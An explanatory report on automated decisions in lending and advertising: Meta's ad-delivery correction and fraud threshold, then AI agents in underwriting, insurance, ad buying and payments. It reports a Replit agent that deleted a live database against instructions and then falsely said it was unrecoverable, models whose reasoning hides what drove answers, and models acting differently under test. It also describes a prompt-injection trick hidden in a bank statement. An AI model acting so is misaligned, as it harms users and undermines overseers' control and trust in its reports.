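In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads shown at least 300 times, from May to August 2024.

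| Share of ads within the limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair. They used ads for products such as golf and hair care and labelled half of them as housing, because Meta might have rejected real housing ads without the label. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it exceeded 10% without the system and was below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average of the corrected ads, so those ads may have been further from the target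 than they appear. The result still shows that the system moved very different ads towards the same mix of viewers.

With the corrective system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair-care ad, the system reduced the number of viewers in both groups compared, so the gap narrowed without either group gaining viewers. The researchers' alternative, which splits the budget between groups, reached more people in every group at lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

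They also found weaknesses in the targets. The targets count appearances, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman scores as perfectly equal. Every ad also counts the same, however often it appears. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of appearances, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race on ads with at least 1,000 appearances and leave most appearances uncorrected. Nobody has shown that Meta did this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers race and gender but not disability or national origin.

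The voluntary part, for job and credit ads, worked less well than the part for housing ads, the only ones with binding targets. Black viewers made up about 43% of the hair-care ad's audience when the researchers labelled it as housing, 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when they gave it no label.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Advertisers must still declare these ads, and Meta may reject those without the right label, according to its *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026. Conduct Atlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found no substantive change in Meta's help page on the subject between late June and 1 August. The page covers labels, not bids, so it is unclear whether Meta still holds the correction to the old targets.

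### A 95% threshold for fraud

Automated systems can also err by approving ads that should not run. In November 2025 Reuters reported, in the first of a series reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that internal documents showed Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win auctions, a practice Meta called "penalty bids". Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some large ones received more than 500 strikes without being banned.

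One document estimated that users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day, which earned Meta about $7 billion a year. Another projected that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but would not give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

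The 95% threshold for banning an advertiser works like a lender's cut-off. By the same break-even arithmetic, it suits a company that considers banning one honest advertiser 19 times as bad as leaving one scammer in place. Caution is reasonable to a degree, since a ban can ruin a small business that depends on its ads, but when a scammer stays, the losses fall on the people who are defrauded.

Suppose the software gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of fraud, and 800 of them are scammers. Each advertiser spends $1,000 a month on ads, and each scammer takes $5,000 a month from users. If Meta bans them all, it loses $1 million a month and 200 honest firms lose their ads. If it bans none, as the 95% rule requires, it keeps the $1 million and users lose $4 million a month. A bank that approves a bad loan and keeps it bears the loss itself, whereas Meta loses money on scam ads only through fines,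 lawsuits and lost trust. According to one document, Meta's revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads, $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

When Meta was unsure whether an advertiser was a scammer, it charged the advertiser more, whereas a bank would refer such a case to a person. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that tests of these higher charges showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. According to internal Meta documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Stone denied that this was a hard limit.

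Two senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In December 2025 Reuters reported that about 19% of Meta's 2024 revenue from China had come from scams and other banned ads. A special team had cut the share to 9% by the end of that year, but Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta said the team had always been temporary. Its documents set a goal of cutting the worldwide share to 6% of revenue by the end of 2026, from an estimated 10.1%.

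When software flagged an ad that a leading Chinese agency had bought, Meta sent it to an employee for a second check but kept showing it in the meantime. The check could take days or never happen. Meta acknowledged in one document that the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives".

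## AI agents in lending, insurance and advertising

Scorecards and underwriting systems took over judging applicants but left people to collect and check the documents. AI agents are now taking on that work. An agent can read a pay stub, notice that the employer's name differs from the one on the application, look for another document that settles the matter and write up the result. In late 2026, agents at banks mostly prepare decisions that a person then makes. Some mortgage lenders let them go further, and agents that buy things can spend within limits the buyer has agreed in advance.

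### Gathering and checking documents

TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank and the sixth largest in North America, uses an AI agent to prepare applications for mortgages and home equity lines of credit. The agent sorts the applicant's documents, extracts the key figures, calculates income, compares the results with some of the bank's policies, checks that the applicant has given the necessary consents and looks for discrepancies. Then it writes a summary for the underwriter, who decides. TD (2026) reports that this preparation used to take 15 hours on average and now takes less than three minutes. The bank also says the results are more accurate, but it gives no error rates and doesn't say how much of the 15 hours was spent waiting.

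*TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the bank had been using the agent since January, and quotes an outside adviser who insists that a person stay accountable for the final decision. How much that protects the bank depends on what the person looks at. Suppose an applicant earns $4,500 a month plus $1,500 of overtime that is about to end, and the new mortgage would cost $2,100 a month. The payment takes 35% of the applicant's income if the agent counts the overtime and 47% if it doesn't. An underwriter who reads only the summary sees only the figure the agent used.

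First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents from the software company Bretton AI on applications for loans backed by the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees part of each loan. The agents search company registers, sanctions lists and news reports, look for signs of fraud and put the findings in one report. The bank's analysts then focus on the risky points. Bretton AI quotes the bank's chief risk officer, Anne Sharkey, as saying that a review that used to take 8–10 hours or longer now takes less than one.

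The bank estimates that the agents free 24,300 hours a year across four kinds of compliance work, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). That is about 12 full-time jobs. When a manager asked whether to cut staff, the chief executive, David Becker, replied, "No, I want you to do twice as much business." If the same analysts handle twice the business, each loan gets half as much of their attention, which is safe only if the agents' reports are good.

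The SBA had already delegated some of its authority to preferred lenders. First Internet Bank's *Small Business Administration (SBA) Loans* explains that these lenders may approve SBA loans without the agency reviewing every step. An AI agent's mistake can therefore cost both the bank and the government money.

### Recommending and deciding

AI tools also write part of the case for a business loan. Bank of Montreal (BMO) has a tool called Aura that drafts commentary for commercial credit submissions. BMO's *Team augmentation* states that underwriters review and correct the draft and remain accountable for the decision. The bank expects to cut underwriting time by roughly half by fiscal 2028. In a pilot that used AI, the American lender Customers Bank closed selected commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60.

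An AI-drafted memo carries less authority than a score, but it can influence a decision in ways that are harder to measure. A lender can count how often its officers override a score, but it cannot easily count how often they would have raised an objection that the draft left out. PYMNTS warns in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) that banks are letting AI score borrowers and draft memos, often without updating their rules.

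Mortgage lenders that use software from Vesta have given agents the most authority. Vesta sells the system that a lender's staff use to process loans, and its customers can assign almost any task in it to an agent instead of a person. In January 2026 the agents were checking new files for missing or conflicting data. By July they were also verifying employment, reviewing credit, clearing the conditions attached to a loan and making underwriting decisions, according to Vesta's *How lenders are running real loans on AI agents*. Vesta's product page, *AI agents for loan operations*, calls these "initial" underwriting decisions and lists running an automated underwriting system among the agents' tasks. An agent that enters the data, runs the system and clears the conditions does much the same work as Countrywide's clerks did in the High Speed Swim Lane.

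The scale of this is unclear. Vesta reports that use of its agents grew by 988% in three months, but gives no starting figure. Its best-known customer, Pennymac, credited automation with making its loan officers about 50% more efficient, but Vesta's *Customer results* shows that these gains came before Pennymac turned on any agents.

Most of Vesta's customers want a person to review every adverse decision, so they don't let an agent refuse a loan, although it could. This makes sense legally, since American lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal and European ones may have to offer a human review. But lenders lose money on the loans they approve, so having people check only the refusals does little to prevent losses.

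AI agents can also commit a lender before an underwriter has seen the file. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant that lets an estate agent request a pre-approval letter for a particular buyer and amount with a single instruction. A pre-approval is conditional, but buyers rely on it when they make offers.

Insurers have started with small claims. In Australia in 2025, Allianz introduced seven AI agents to handle claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts. They check the policy and the weather, look for signs of fraud, and calculate a payment. An employee then decides whether to pay.

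### Buying ads and making payments

Meta's Advantage+ spends advertisers' money on ads that Meta itself sells, whereas an ad-buying agent works for the advertiser and can compare several sellers. In October 2025 a group of advertising technology companies, including Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3, published the Ad Context Protocol, a common format for these agents to ask sellers what they have available and place orders. A seller can hold an order until a person approves it. Google was more cautious that month, releasing a tool for connecting AI agents to its advertisers' accounts that, in its first version, could read campaign results but not change a bid or a budget.

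A shop that receives an order from a shopper's AI agent needs proof that the cardholder agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, handles this with mandates, which are records of what the buyer has authorized. Each carries a digital signature that reveals any later change. If the buyer is present, the mandate covers one basket at one price, which amounts to human sign-off. A buyer who will be away signs instructions in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets at up to $150 each when they go on sale. The agent may then buy without asking again if the order fits those instructions.

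A mandate can establish who agreed to what, but the agent could still make a bad purchase, such as a $150 seat behind a pillar. A limit on each purchase also doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend up to $60 whenever office supplies run low can spend $6,000 in a hundred orders, so the buyer also needs a cap on the total, like the premium limit in a Lloyd's coverholder's contract. That cap is more reliable if a system separate from the one spending the money enforces it. Meta's cost caps were part of its own ad-buying system and failed in 2023, but a limit set by the advertiser's card company would still have held. Forster (2026), in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*, sees possible savings for bank customers who use agents but also reasons for them and their banks to be careful.

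### How users extend an agent's autonomy

The best data on how people come to trust agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks permission before each action. Users can instead let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

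Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the next stop. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

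Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruption data only partly support this. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data also include only problems that users noticed, so the number they missed is unknown.

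A second set of data covers nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a person involved are probably lower.

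Almost half of these actions were in software engineering, and finance made up no more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to check that it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take much more effort, which could slow adoption. This difficulty could also make adoption riskier if lenders copy programmers' habits without having their quick tests. Suppliers are encouraging banks to move quickly. In June, Anthropic's own head of banking told a New York conference that the future was agents working autonomously alongside employees (Ni, 2026, *Stop prompting, start delegating*).

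### How an agent differs from a scorecard

A scorecard can only return a number, but an agent can take any action its tools permit, so a lender can't list in advance everything it might do. An agent that can send email might ask an applicant's employer for a pay record, which could be helpful but could also reveal to the employer that the applicant is about to move away.

Applicants can also influence an agent in a new way, by putting instructions in the documents they submit. Lying on a scored application changes an answer but not the scoring rules. An agent reads whole documents, and a language model does not reliably separate what it is reading from the instructions it has been given. Someone could hide a line of white text in a bank statement telling the agent to treat the income as verified, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

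A supplier can change an agent's behaviour by releasing a new model, even if the lender's written instructions stay the same. A new version of Freddie Mac's underwriting system also led it to accept far more loans, but Freddie Mac built the system and could test the new version on old applications first. A lender that uses a supplier's model has to run that test itself, and may have to repeat it several times a year.

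Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a loan file takes 50 steps, the chance that every step is right is about 60% (0.99^50). Out of 1,000 files, about 395 would contain at least one mistake.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

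To get 99% of 50-step files completely right, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them, and both assumptions are too simple. Some mistakes do no harm, and an agent may notice a wrong total and fix it.

Checking an agent's work along the way helps a great deal. If a person or another program inspected the work after every ten steps, never rejected good work, caught nine in ten faulty stretches and had the agent redo them, about 95% of finished files would be right.

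### Agents that depart from their instructions

Agents can also fail by doing something they were told not to do, which a reliability figure doesn't capture. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then said the data could not be restored, but he recovered them.

A lender would find it hard to spot departures like this if they were rare. If an agent broke its instructions on 1% of 10,000 loan files, a lender that audited 500 at random would find, on average, about five of the 100 bad ones, and an auditor might take five cases for ordinary mistakes.

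### Controls, and what agents make easier

Lenders have adapted controls they use for employees. Vesta advises starting with one task on one type of loan. The lender writes instructions in plain English and lists what the agent may do and when it must hand the loan to a person. The lender then reviews the agent's work before giving it more to do. Most of Vesta's customers begin with contained work such as refinancing, where they already hold much of the data. Vesta lets each lender decide how much checking is enough before the agent takes on the next task.

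An agent's log is more complete than the notes most loan officers leave. Vesta records each action an agent takes, with the reasoning and documents behind it, and Sundeep Mathur, Tavant's vice president of fintech, expects auditors to ask for such records. The logged actions are more reliable than the logged reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models' written reasoning often omitted a hint that had determined their answer.

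Agents are also easier to test than people. Freddie Mac's underwriters needed six months to review 1,000 loans. At three minutes a file, an agent could review 1,000 old files in 50 hours, or 50 copies could do it in one, and the lender could repeat the test after each new release. If a release does worse, the lender can return to the old one, provided the supplier still offers it, an option it doesn't have with loan officers who pick up a bad habit. However, some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards.

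In principle, a lender can easily halt an agent by withdrawing its access, but this is harder if the lender no longer has the staff to take over. Vesta sells its agents partly as a way to handle refinancing booms without hiring, and a lender that relied on them in a boom would have nobody ready to do the work by hand.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider how much authority an AI agent should get. They argue that delegating a task also means assigning authority and responsibility for the result, which today's agent systems mostly fail to do. They say that before the work starts, the person or agent delegating should set the agent's role, its budget, how often it reports and how much it may decide for itself.

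Their central rule is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If a task is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator should split it into smaller parts until each part can be checked. When something goes wrong, the response depends on whether the damage can be undone. If an agent fails to sort some documents, another can replace it, but a failure in an important, irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person.

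On a mortgage, the rule would work well for verification. A second program can compare the agent's income figure with the pay stubs, and the lender can correct any error before closing. Paying out the loan is very hard to undo, so that step would need a person or a hard stop. The rule works less well for the risk judgement. Even if a lender breaks the question of whether a borrower will repay into smaller parts, nobody can check the answer for years. Lenders can test these judgements only across thousands of loans, as Freddie Mac tested its scores.

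Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise. An agent that takes three minutes per loan summary produces 160 in an eight-hour day, while an underwriter who needs 20 minutes to check one properly gets through 24. The lender must then hire more underwriters, check only a sample or check each file more quickly. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* highlights a related recommendation that people keep doing some of the tasks so they don't lose the skill.

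The paper proposes the framework but does not test it on real work. Parts of the framework assume markets in which agents bid for tasks under self-enforcing contracts, which is very different from how a bank buys software. The rules about checking and reversibility don't depend on those markets.

### What supervisors and loan buyers require

American banks have long followed supervisors' guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Supervisors expect a bank to test each model independently, monitor its results and keep a list of the models it uses. The 2011 version of the guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A scorecard clearly fits that definition, an agent that calculates income might, and an agent that drafts a credit memo probably doesn't. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and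 the FDIC replaced the guidance with a revised version that does not cover generative and agentic AI. Banks must still run their agents safely under the general rules, but they no longer have a standard method for doing so.

Other supervisors have taken the opposite approach. Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline in September 2025 that takes effect in May 2027. It covers AI methods that process data to generate results, which would include TD's mortgage agent. Singapore's central bank proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly include agents.

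The most immediate AI rules for American mortgage lenders come from the companies that buy their loans. Since August 2026, Fannie Mae has required lenders that use AI on loans for it to have written policies, someone responsible for reviewing them every year, and equivalent controls over suppliers. Its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) also requires lenders to disclose on request what AI they use and how. Freddie Mac's requirements took effect in March and are more detailed on audits and security, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

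Under Fannie Mae's April letter, a lender is responsible for AI built into a supplier's platform, as National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* points out. A lender whose agent wrongly clears a loan condition therefore cannot blame the company that made the agent. The letter does not mention agents or require a person to approve anything.
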